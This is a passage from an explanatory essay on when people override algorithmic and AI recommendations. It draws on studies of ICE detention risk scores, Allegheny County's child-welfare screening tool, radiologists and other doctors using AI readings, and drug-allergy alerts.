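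A falling override rate isn't a reliable sign of improvement either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct barely changed, so following the recommendations more often had not made the judges noticeably more accurate.

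The lowest override rates come from immigration detention. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a tool that assesses the risk that a person will abscond or endanger the public. Until June 2017, it could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and made referrals much rarer, after which the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) used this sudden change to measure its effect and found that releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

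The people ICE arrested had not suddenly become more dangerous, so an officer who trusted the tool only as far as it deserved should have begun to override it much more often. Officers overrode it only slightly more. Hausman reports that even before the change, they had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. ICE had also changed how the tool scored the risk of absconding, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from the missing recommendation alone. Evans and Koulish (2020), who obtained the algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences had shaped it all along.

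The override rate at ICE is close to zero, more likely because officers answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence than because the tool is excellent. After June 2017, supervisors became more likely to reverse officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

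## Child-welfare screeners faced with miscalculated scores

Staff who screen reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, override far more readily than ICE officers do, though they need a supervisor's approval for some overrides. The county introduced its risk score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), in August 2016. For more than a year, a software fault made the tool display some wrong scores, which let researchers see whether staff would follow them.

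### County records and the caller's allegation

A referral is a report about a family. State law requires the county to investigate referrals that allege abuse. Most referrals allege neglect, and staff can choose whether to investigate those. A call screener gathers information and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides.

The AFST gives each referral a score from 1 to 20. The first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the referral. Since November 2018 the tool has predicted only removal from home. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's human services department, describes this as the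 probability of safety problems so serious that a judge orders a removal.

The inputs come from linked county records on the children, their parents, other people in the household and the alleged perpetrators. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that they include earlier referrals, birth records, and contact with courts, jail and other county services. Race is not an input.

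The score also omits the allegation itself. A caseworker told Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, that the score would leave it out even if it was "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". Almost every caller therefore supplies facts that the score doesn't include. Most are far less decisive than a murder, and the screener has to judge how much each one matters.

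In the first version, a foster-care score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could still approve a decision not to investigate and document the reasons. Staff could decide either way on other discretionary referrals without special approval.

### What staff did when the displayed score was wrong

When the tool looked up a family's records, the database sometimes returned a zero instead of the true value, so the calculation could omit part of the family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores so that they could compare the displayed score with a corrected one for each referral. The two were usually equal or close. Some differences had an ordinary cause, such as staff later identifying a different person as the perpetrator.

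The analysis covers 11,802 referrals in which staff saw a score and could choose whether to investigate. To check that staff were using the tool at all, the researchers also looked at decisions from the 19 months before the county adopted it. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after, probably because it investigates as many as it has staff for. But it chose different referrals once it had the tool. Among referrals with a corrected foster-care score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

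The main comparisons are between referrals with similar displayed scores but different corrected ones:

| Displayed score | Corrected score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" investigation | Any | 66% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | Below the mandatory cut-off | 57% |
| 11–15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
| 11–15 | Equal to or lower than displayed | About 30% |

Staff overrode 34% of all the "mandatory" investigations they saw, and 43% of those shown as mandatory only because of an error. They were also about twice as likely to investigate a referral with a displayed score of 11–15 when that score was too low. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, which they seemed to correct only at the top of the scale. It is probably easier to spot a serious entry in a family's file than to realise that little in the file supports a high score, especially as the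 tool displayed no reasons for its scores.

The investigators' findings support the staff's choices. Among families investigated after a displayed score of 11–15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so they were not following it. But they can read the same family history as the screener, and we don't know what they would have found in the homes they did not visit.

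Among referrals with a corrected foster-care score of 18 or more, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the error was more than 12 points. This suggests that the displayed score did not affect those decisions, yet introducing the tool had apparently raised the share investigated in the same group by 13 percentage points. Large errors were rare, so the estimates for them may be imprecise. Having the tool may also have prompted staff to read the records more carefully, even when the score was wrong.

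### Why staff could catch the errors

Staff still had the call and the county database, which the fault did not affect. Screeners can look up every input to the score, although they often don't have time to read it all. Caseworkers also assess a referral and make a recommendation before they run the tool and see the score, which is good protection against automation bias, or following an output despite evidence against it.

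A screener who heard a worrying allegation, read a long history of earlier referrals and then saw a score of 11 could disagree with it without knowing that the tool had a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. They add that such a display could also have done harm, by persuading staff that they no longer needed to read the original records.

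A miscalculated score is a different problem from a decisive fact that falls outside the inputs. The missing entries were supposed to be inputs, and the county's database held the correct values all along. Once the county repaired the lookups, later scores no longer had this error. The repair would not have helped in a broken-leg case, where the model calculates its score correctly but still lacks the decisive fact.

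The study therefore shows that experienced staff can compensate for wrong inputs when they can see the right ones. It is much weaker evidence that they can recognise decisive outside facts. Most of its comparisons treat the corrected score as the standard, so they don't count it as a success when a screener rightly rejects a correctly calculated score because of something the caller said. This also means we can't conclude that these screeners were better than the bail judges who mostly did worse than their algorithm, since the study of those judges measured what defendants went on to do.

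### Did overrides make screening fairer?

Over half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its population is Black. Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened between August 2016 and May 2018 if the tool had made every discretionary decision, with an investigation for each score of 15 or more. After they had written their paper, the county sent them better data, which Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used to redo the analysis:

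| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff decisions produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. Part of the difference could arise because about 59% of these children would have been investigated under the hypothetical rule, while staff investigated about 47%. But Cheng and colleagues had tried other cut-offs in the original data, and the tool alone always produced the larger gap. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, contrasts this with research on judges, whose overrides more often favour white defendants.

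Rittenhouse and colleagues object that nobody designed the AFST to work without people, so the comparison is purely theoretical. They instead compare decisions staff made with the tool to those staff made without it. In their data, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation before the tool was introduced, and the gap shrank by 3.3 points afterwards. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county and have interests in a data consultancy. That is a reason to treat the findings with care, but their comparison is more relevant to a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool.

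These findings are compatible because a tool can recommend investigations with a wide racial gap and still narrow the gap in staff decisions, if it changes those decisions where staff were least consistent. The gap narrowed most for scores of 18 to 20, by 6 points, or 65% of the earlier gap. For most of these referrals, an investigation is the default and staff need approval to avoid it. Limiting overrides therefore seems to have narrowed the gap at the top of the scale, even though letting the tool make every decision would have widened the overall gap. The improvement across all referrals partly faded in later years, but the improvement for high scores lasted.

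A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because if one group of children is in more danger on average, equal rates of investigation would leave some children in that group unprotected. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also estimated the gap between Black and white children with the same chance of entering foster care within six months if left at home. That gap fell from roughly 9–10 points to 6–7. This is better evidence of fairness than the raw gap, but it assumes that judges order removals for Black and white families by the same standard.

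### Did overrides make screening more accurate?

Cheng and colleagues originally reported that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for staff using it. With the county's better data, staff did better, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the tool. Stapleton and colleagues rightly withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate.

Their measure is a more serious problem than the data, because the decision whether to investigate affects both outcomes used to judge it. The measure counts an investigation as correct if the child was removed within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. But an investigation can lead to a removal that would not otherwise have taken place, or to help that prevents one. This is worse than the selective-labels problem in bail, where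 researchers at least know that a released defendant had the chance to offend.

The evidence is stronger that staff did better with the tool than without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted referrals that the county did not investigate and in which a child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals involving white children, and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Investigations that substantiated no allegation also became less common. The reduction in missed cases came from referrals with high scores. The evidence favours giving staff the score but does not show whether their overrides improved on it.

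### Removal within two years and danger today

Comparing staff with the tool on the outcome it predicts may be the wrong test, because staff were trying to answer a different question. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. These workers distinguished risk, the chance of future harm, from safety, which is whether the child is in danger now. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether a parent was drunk or high, and whether anybody had left the child alone. A child with nothing to eat needs help today, regardless of the chance of removal in the next two years.

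The tool's designers knew that staff focus on immediate safety and wanted the score to draw attention to longer-term risk. That use is sensible, but the score becomes a problem when its two-year forecast is treated as a recommendation about what to do today. The model estimates how likely removal is if the county investigates, not how much good an investigation would do.

In one referral, a judge had told the county to look into a family after a child's juvenile probation hearing. The family had several earlier referrals and had used public mental-health services more than 50 times, and its score was 20. But the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. Custody is easy to verify, and it removes the main reason to investigate now. The forecast could still be right, since a judge could order a removal after the child's release. The case for skipping an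 investigation would be weaker if there were other children at home.

Other overrides are harder to assess. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the researchers, mentions a worker who dismissed a prison record from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the present. A formula based on thousands of families is probably a better guide to how much such a record matters for predicting a child's removal from home within two years. But the worker was looking for signs that the parents were abusing drugs, and the old record may well have been useless for that.

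Workers also doubted that removal is a good stand-in for abuse or neglect. They said many children enter foster care after a conflict with their parents, and a family can need help even when there is no prospect of removal. One pointed out that only the county can remove a child, so the county's own involvement raises the chance of removal. But Cheng and colleagues cite research in which children with higher scores had more hospital stays for injuries, so the score does carry information about harm, even if removal is an imperfect measure of it.

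Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that workers' reliance on the tool depended on what they knew about a family's circumstances, the mismatch between the tool's aims and their own, their beliefs about the tool's limits, and pressure from the organisation. An override rate reflects all of these, so a fall could mean that staff trust the score more or that they are tired of justifying themselves.

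Screeners can also use "the tool lacks context" to excuse any disagreement with a score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and focused on very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they attributed the conflict to the score's reliance on history and lack of context, and they seldom changed their decision. This explanation is often true, since the score does omit the allegation, but a screener with poor judgement could give it too. Allegheny's screeners also rarely learn what happened to a family after their recommendation, so they have little chance to find out whether their own judgement is poor.

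A score may be most useful when it leaves staff free to concentrate on the allegation. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) randomised workers' access to scores from a different child-protection tool. As Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise it, access reduced hospital stays for child injuries, and the results suggest that screeners could pay more attention to other important details of the report. The tool gave a score but no default decision, so staff could use it without overriding anything.

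### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The county still uses the AFST. In October 2026, the Allegheny County DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* said that the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. This description is easier to understand than one based on court-ordered removal, but it hides the mismatch that workers complain about.

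Under the current rules, a score above 17 for a family with a child of 16 or younger triggers a high-risk protocol. The screener sees a notice instead of the score, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. A low-risk protocol recommends no investigation when the score is 12 or less and every child is older than six, and staff can override that without approval. A screener can therefore act alone on a frightening allegation about a low-scoring family, but needs a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation after learning that a child in a high-scoring family is already in custody.

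Oregon stopped using a child-welfare algorithm, and California abandoned plans for one, partly because of worries about racial disparities. In Allegheny, the staff who saw the faulty scores had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people who joined later would be as good at noticing errors. The tool launched a decade ago, so a growing share of screeners have presumably never done the job without a score.

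## Doctors given AI readings that are wrong or lack the patient's history

Doctors in many experiments see an AI system's answer, which is sometimes wrong, while they are still working out what a scan shows, whereas screeners in Allegheny County form their own view of a family before they see its score. In most of these experiments, everything relevant is in the scan or case description, so they test whether doctors can spot a mistake, not whether they can recognise a decisive outside fact. A large experiment with chest X-rays comes closer to testing whether doctors can recognise such a fact, because some of its radiologists had a patient history that the AI was not given.

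### Two kinds of error in a flight simulator

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had student volunteers fly a simulated aircraft. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The rest worked without it and performed better. Aviation Today (2000) reports that there were 80 volunteers and that those using only the flight instruments responded correctly far more often.

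The students with the computer could make both kinds of error that automation bias covers. They could follow bad advice despite contrary evidence, which is an error of commission, or miss something the computer did not flag, which is an error of omission. A false warning of cancer at least gives a doctor a specific claim to check, but to catch a cancer the computer missed, the doctor has to search the whole scan as carefully as if there were no computer.

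An eye-tracking study of mammograms suggests that wrong AI readings are hard to override. Radiologists typically found 71% of the cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly marked the scan as clear, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Advice to "think critically" about the output may therefore come too late, because a radiologist who never looks at a tumour cannot weigh it against the AI's reading. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" hides several different mechanisms, and that the usual remedies of training and new procedures don't address all of them.

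### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, describes how each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and some of these ratings were wrong. Inside Precision Medicine reports the results for the two ends of the experience range:

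| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | Almost 80% | Less than 20% |
| Very experienced (over 15 years on average) | 82% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced doctors gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare doctors given wrong suggestions with doctors given right ones, rather than with doctors given none. For example, if the novices would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, help from right suggestions would account for 20 points of the 60-point gap between their results with right and wrong suggestions.

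### Explanations and training were not enough

Many designers hope that doctors who can see why an AI system reached its answer will notice when the reasons are bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine written cases each of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The AI used only the chest X-ray, while the clinicians also read about the patient's symptoms and examination.

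Good AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by about 11 points. Half the clinicians saw explanations, which were images marking the areas the model relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images could show that a model was using something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the clinicians who saw them did not recover the lost accuracy, perhaps because they did not understand the images or did not have time to think about them.

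Training does not seem to solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered half the doctors the original recommendations and the other half a version with errors planted in three of the six. About 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

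Doctors offered the original advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. This is an average over all six cases, three of which had no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on average in the other three.

The doctors in this trial and the mammogram experiment may have been reasonable to trust the AI. Someone who gives a very accurate adviser the right weight will still accept some of its mistakes, and an experimenter who plants mistakes in half the cases makes the adviser much less accurate than its users have reason to expect. The pilots' instruments and the irrelevant bone density are better evidence of automation bias, because people in those cases had a specific reason to doubt the output. To find out whether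 doctors rely on AI too much overall, we need trials that also count how often they reject good advice.

### Trials from 2026 that count both kinds of mistake

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of CORA, a system that uses a language model to search medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and shows sources for its answer. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

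The published counts are detailed enough to work out who was right in each of the 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right 644 times, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better by always accepting its answer. They rejected a wrong answer from CORA 31 times but ended up with a wrong answer 67 times when CORA's was right, so harmful overrides outnumbered useful ones by more than two to one. If the doctors had known each time whether their own answer or CORA's was right, they would have scored 94%.

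Automation bias is the smaller problem here. CORA led doctors to abandon a correct answer at most 17 times, while they kept their own wrong answer, or switched to another wrong one, 61 times. The questions came from public test sets that may have been in the language model's training data, which would inflate CORA's results. They also contained all the relevant facts, so these doctors had no private information about a patient to justify an override.

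The displayed sources strongly affected whether doctors kept their own correct answers, or were at least strongly associated with it. When doctors thought a source supported a wrong answer from CORA, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases. When they saw no support, they kept it in 23 of 25. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged which sources were supportive, so some may have found a source convincing because they had already decided that CORA was right. Still, it was reasonable to consider the sources, because CORA was right 93% of the time on questions where most doctors saw support, compared with 66% on the others. Missing support was the best warning doctors had that an answer might be wrong, and a misleading citation removes that warning.

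Two trials with pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, show that a doctor's agreement with a wrong AI output is poor evidence that automation bias caused the error. Difficult samples are difficult for both people and AI, so both can make the same mistake independently. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted readings of lung samples. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without the AI was already wrong, and only 12 changed from right to wrong.

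In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and made a correct answer wrong 38 times, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

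### Chest X-rays with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied how much the doctor knew about the patient, which none of the trials above did. Their experiment involved 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients from Stanford University's hospitals.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions from the image alone. A radiologist normally also has the treating doctor's notes, the patient's temperature and pulse, and laboratory results. Suppose an X-ray shows a cloudy patch in the lung, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the notes mention a persistent cough, pneumonia is likely. Without a cough, the patch is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a more serious possibility.

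The patient's history is missing from the model's inputs mainly for practical reasons. Somebody has to remove identifying details from written notes by hand before researchers can use the notes, so large collections of notes are much harder to assemble than large collections of images.

The researchers varied both kinds of information, which gave four conditions:

| | No AI prediction | AI prediction |
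|---|---|---|
| **No history** | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| **History** | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The researchers ran the experiment in three ways. In the largest version, 159 radiologists assessed 15 patients in each condition and never saw the same patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so they would forget their earlier answers. A third group of 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The second and third versions let the researchers compare each radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI.

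For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers set the standard by asking five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai hospital to read every case with its history. They counted a finding as present if the five radiologists' average probability was above 50%. A participant's error is the distance between the stated probability and this standard, so answering 30% when the finding is absent gives an error of 0.3.

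### The AI did not help on average, and history did

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC (the ranking measure from the probation studies) of 0.85. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own probability estimates towards them, closing about 18% of the average gap. But their average error, which was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, rose by a statistically insignificant 0.003 with the AI.

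That average combines gains and losses. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when its prediction was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a finding out. The researchers randomly offered some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

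Giving radiologists the patient's history reduced their average error by 0.009, or 4%, and the effect was about the same with and without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists hold useful information that the AI lacks, which gives some support to overrides.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The Mount Sinai experts had also read the history, so a participant who reads it will naturally move closer to their opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. When the researchers replaced the experts' opinion with the average opinion of participants who had seen only the image, the benefit of history disappeared. But that test is biased against history, because it counts a diagnosis as a mistake when the history correctly changes it. The benefit was also statistically insignificant when the researchers kept only the cases on which the experts had a clear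 view.

So the patient's history probably helped a little on average. The 4% improvement could come from a slight gain with most patients or a very large one with a few, and the published results don't show which. Only a very large gain with a few patients would resemble Meehl's broken leg.

### Two mistakes in combining the readings

If radiologists had combined their own reading with the AI's correctly, they could only have gained from seeing it, on average. A simple statistical formula that used both readings reached an AUC of 0.88, better than either the AI or 86% of the radiologists. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' behaviour with this equation:

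log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(own odds)

A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more common its prediction is among patients with the finding than among those without it. Someone who combines this evidence perfectly with their own knowledge has b = 1 and d = 1, and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know.

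The radiologists' first mistake was to give the AI too little weight. The best estimates of the weights are b = 0.26 for the AI's evidence and d = 0.88 for their own, so the AI's evidence got about a quarter of the weight it should have had. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a cloudy patch at 20%, and the AI gives a prediction that is four times as common in patients who have one as in patients who don't. If the two readings are independent, the right answer is 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only about 30%.

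The second mistake was to treat the AI's reading as independent evidence, even though the AI and the radiologist had looked at the same image. If the AI's prediction came from the same faint shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account, it adds nothing, and the radiologist should stay at 20% but still goes up to 30%.

The right revision can even be in the opposite direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a fairly obvious patch on an X-ray and estimates a 60% chance that it is positive, but the AI predicts 30%. That prediction is a reason to lower the estimate, because the AI would usually give a much higher figure for an X-ray like that. This holds even though 30% is well above the average in the experiment, where roughly 15% of readings were positive by the experts' standard. Radiologists tended to raise their estimates when they saw middling predictions, although the correct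 revision was usually downwards.

Sorting the assessments by the size and direction of the correct revision shows how the gains and losses cancelled out:

| Correct revision, compared with that of someone who treats the readings as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 25% | −0.095 |
| Same direction, smaller | 52% | +0.032 |
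| Opposite direction | 23% | +0.042 |

A radiologist who only underrates the AI is still better off with it than without it, because they move in the right direction, though not far enough. Good information becomes harmful only when the radiologist makes the second mistake, which is to ignore the overlap between the AI's reading and their own. The researchers tried versions of the equation that allow for this overlap, but the version that ignores it fitted the radiologists' behaviour best.

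These findings are compatible with the experiments on automation bias because they are about different things. Dratsch's radiologists followed the AI's rating too often when it was wrong. Agarwal's gave the AI too little weight across all cases, including those where it was right. CORA's users did both, giving up 17 correct answers and failing to accept 61 better ones. Doctors also dismiss many drug-safety warnings, but that doesn't mean they never trust a computer too much. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI, or less, will therefore fix some errors and cause others. They need to know which of their reasons for disagreement the AI has already taken into account, which probably include a shadow on the X-ray but don't include a cough in the notes.

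Results varied widely among radiologists, and 48% of them improved with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI predicted who would improve. Agarwal and colleagues cite a newer analysis in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI.

### Dividing the X-rays between radiologists and the AI

If doctors are bad at combining the AI's reading with their own, a hospital can stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether it was best to assign the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and estimated from the participants' decisions that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

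For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a missed finding is extremely costly, a radiologist should take part in about 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. Having radiologists work with the AI is rarely the best option. When the AI is confident and its help improves their readings, the AI does even better alone, and when it is uncertain, radiologists do better without it. The AI also doesn't speed radiologists up, so no time is saved to offset the errors.

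If radiologists reasoned perfectly, the AI would still handle some easy cases alone, but once missed findings were serious enough, radiologists would handle the rest with its help. The recommendation that radiologists and the AI work separately is therefore based on how these radiologists behaved in an experiment. Better training might change it, though the 20-hour course in Pakistan is not an encouraging precedent.

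Under this division, every case that goes to the AI alone is read without the patient's history. The AI's prediction, which is based only on the image, determines who reads the X-ray. If the image looks clear, nobody in radiology opens the notes, however alarming they are. A confident prediction doesn't protect against this, because it doesn't account for the notes either.

This division of cases can still reduce errors on average. Suppose the AI would make five errors in 1,000 X-rays that it confidently calls clear, all in patients whose history should have changed the reading. Radiologists with the notes would get those five right but make fifteen mistakes elsewhere. Giving all 1,000 to the AI would mean ten fewer errors overall, but those five patients would all get the wrong reading. The calculation by Agarwal and colleagues includes such errors only as part of an average, so a hospital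 can't use it to identify which patients would be misread.

A hospital could recover some of this by checking the notes before it assigns the X-ray. It could keep a short list of facts that always send a patient to a radiologist, like Meehl's "stop" items, and a language model could now search the notes for them. Researchers have trained more elaborate rules for dividing cases between AI and radiologists, but a rule that uses only the image will still miss facts that appear only in the notes. The treating doctor, who usually wrote the notes, is a second safeguard if the X-ray report states plainly that nobody considered the notes.

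### Do doctors and AI do better together?

Doctors in Chanda's study did better with CORA than without it, scoring 82.6% rather than 70.8%, but CORA alone was right more often, at 87.5%.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis cited in the first section, uses a stricter standard, comparing human-AI combinations with the better of the two alone. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. On average, the combinations fell short of that standard by 0.23 standard deviations, a small to moderate gap. According to MIT Sloan's summary, combinations were more likely to succeed in creative tasks and in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI.

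That second pattern fits the X-ray experiment, where the AI was better than most of the radiologists and they gained nothing from it on average. One likely reason is that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when it is wrong. AI systems have improved a great deal since mid-2023, so doctors probably outperform them at fewer tasks now than in these experiments. But a doctor who knows something about a patient that the AI wasn't given can still judge that patient's case better, even when the AI is better at the task overall.

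Newer trials with language models mostly show the same order. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 did not do significantly better than doctors using only conventional resources, although GPT-4 did very well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a later trial in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. It also cites a newer meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which doctors with a language model outperformed doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis. This does not contradict Vaccaro's result, because it compares doctors using a model with unaided doctors, not with the model alone. *AI Consilium* warns that the effects vary widely and that journals may have published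 too few negative results.

One promising change is to have the doctor and the AI assess the case independently before the AI writes a synthesis of both views. In a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians used a system that worked this way. Diagnoses were better than with conventional resources, but again the doctors with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

Another option is to stop relying on the doctor to combine the AI's reading with the other evidence. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Researchers pooled diagnoses from people and AI models, and the mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI alone because the two tend to make different errors. The formula that reached an AUC of 0.88 on the chest X-rays worked on the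 same principle, and it also drew on the patient's history through the opinions of radiologists who had read it. It combined a doctor's opinion with other evidence better than the doctor did, which is consistent with Meehl's work.

In the experiment, radiologists had no reason to misstate their estimates, because no formula would combine them with the AI's. In a hospital that uses such a formula, a radiologist who has read something alarming in the notes may enter 99% instead of her real estimate of 70%, because she knows the formula will average her number with the AI's 5%. Agarwal and colleagues leave this kind of strategic reporting to future research.

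## Drug-safety warnings that doctors dismiss

Doctors sometimes follow wrong AI diagnoses, but when they prescribe drugs on a computer, they override most of the safety warnings. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes how hospitals usually generate these warnings. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it and the patient's electronic record against a database of fixed rules. The rules cover recorded allergies, conflicts with the patient's other drugs, duplicate drugs, unusual doses, and drugs that are risky at the patient's age or level of kidney function. If a rule matches, a warning appears. The doctor can change the order or override the warning by keeping the order, often after picking a reason from a menu.

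The rules that trigger allergy warnings can be very broad. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examines the warnings at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. If a patient has a recorded allergy to morphine, ordering either morphine or codeine, a related drug, triggers a warning. An allergy to the antibiotic Bactrim triggers a warning about furosemide, a drug for fluid retention, because the database puts both in one allergen group. The hospital's software issued 101,492 allergy warnings in 2023, but only 9.7% were for a drug that was itself on the patient's allergy list.

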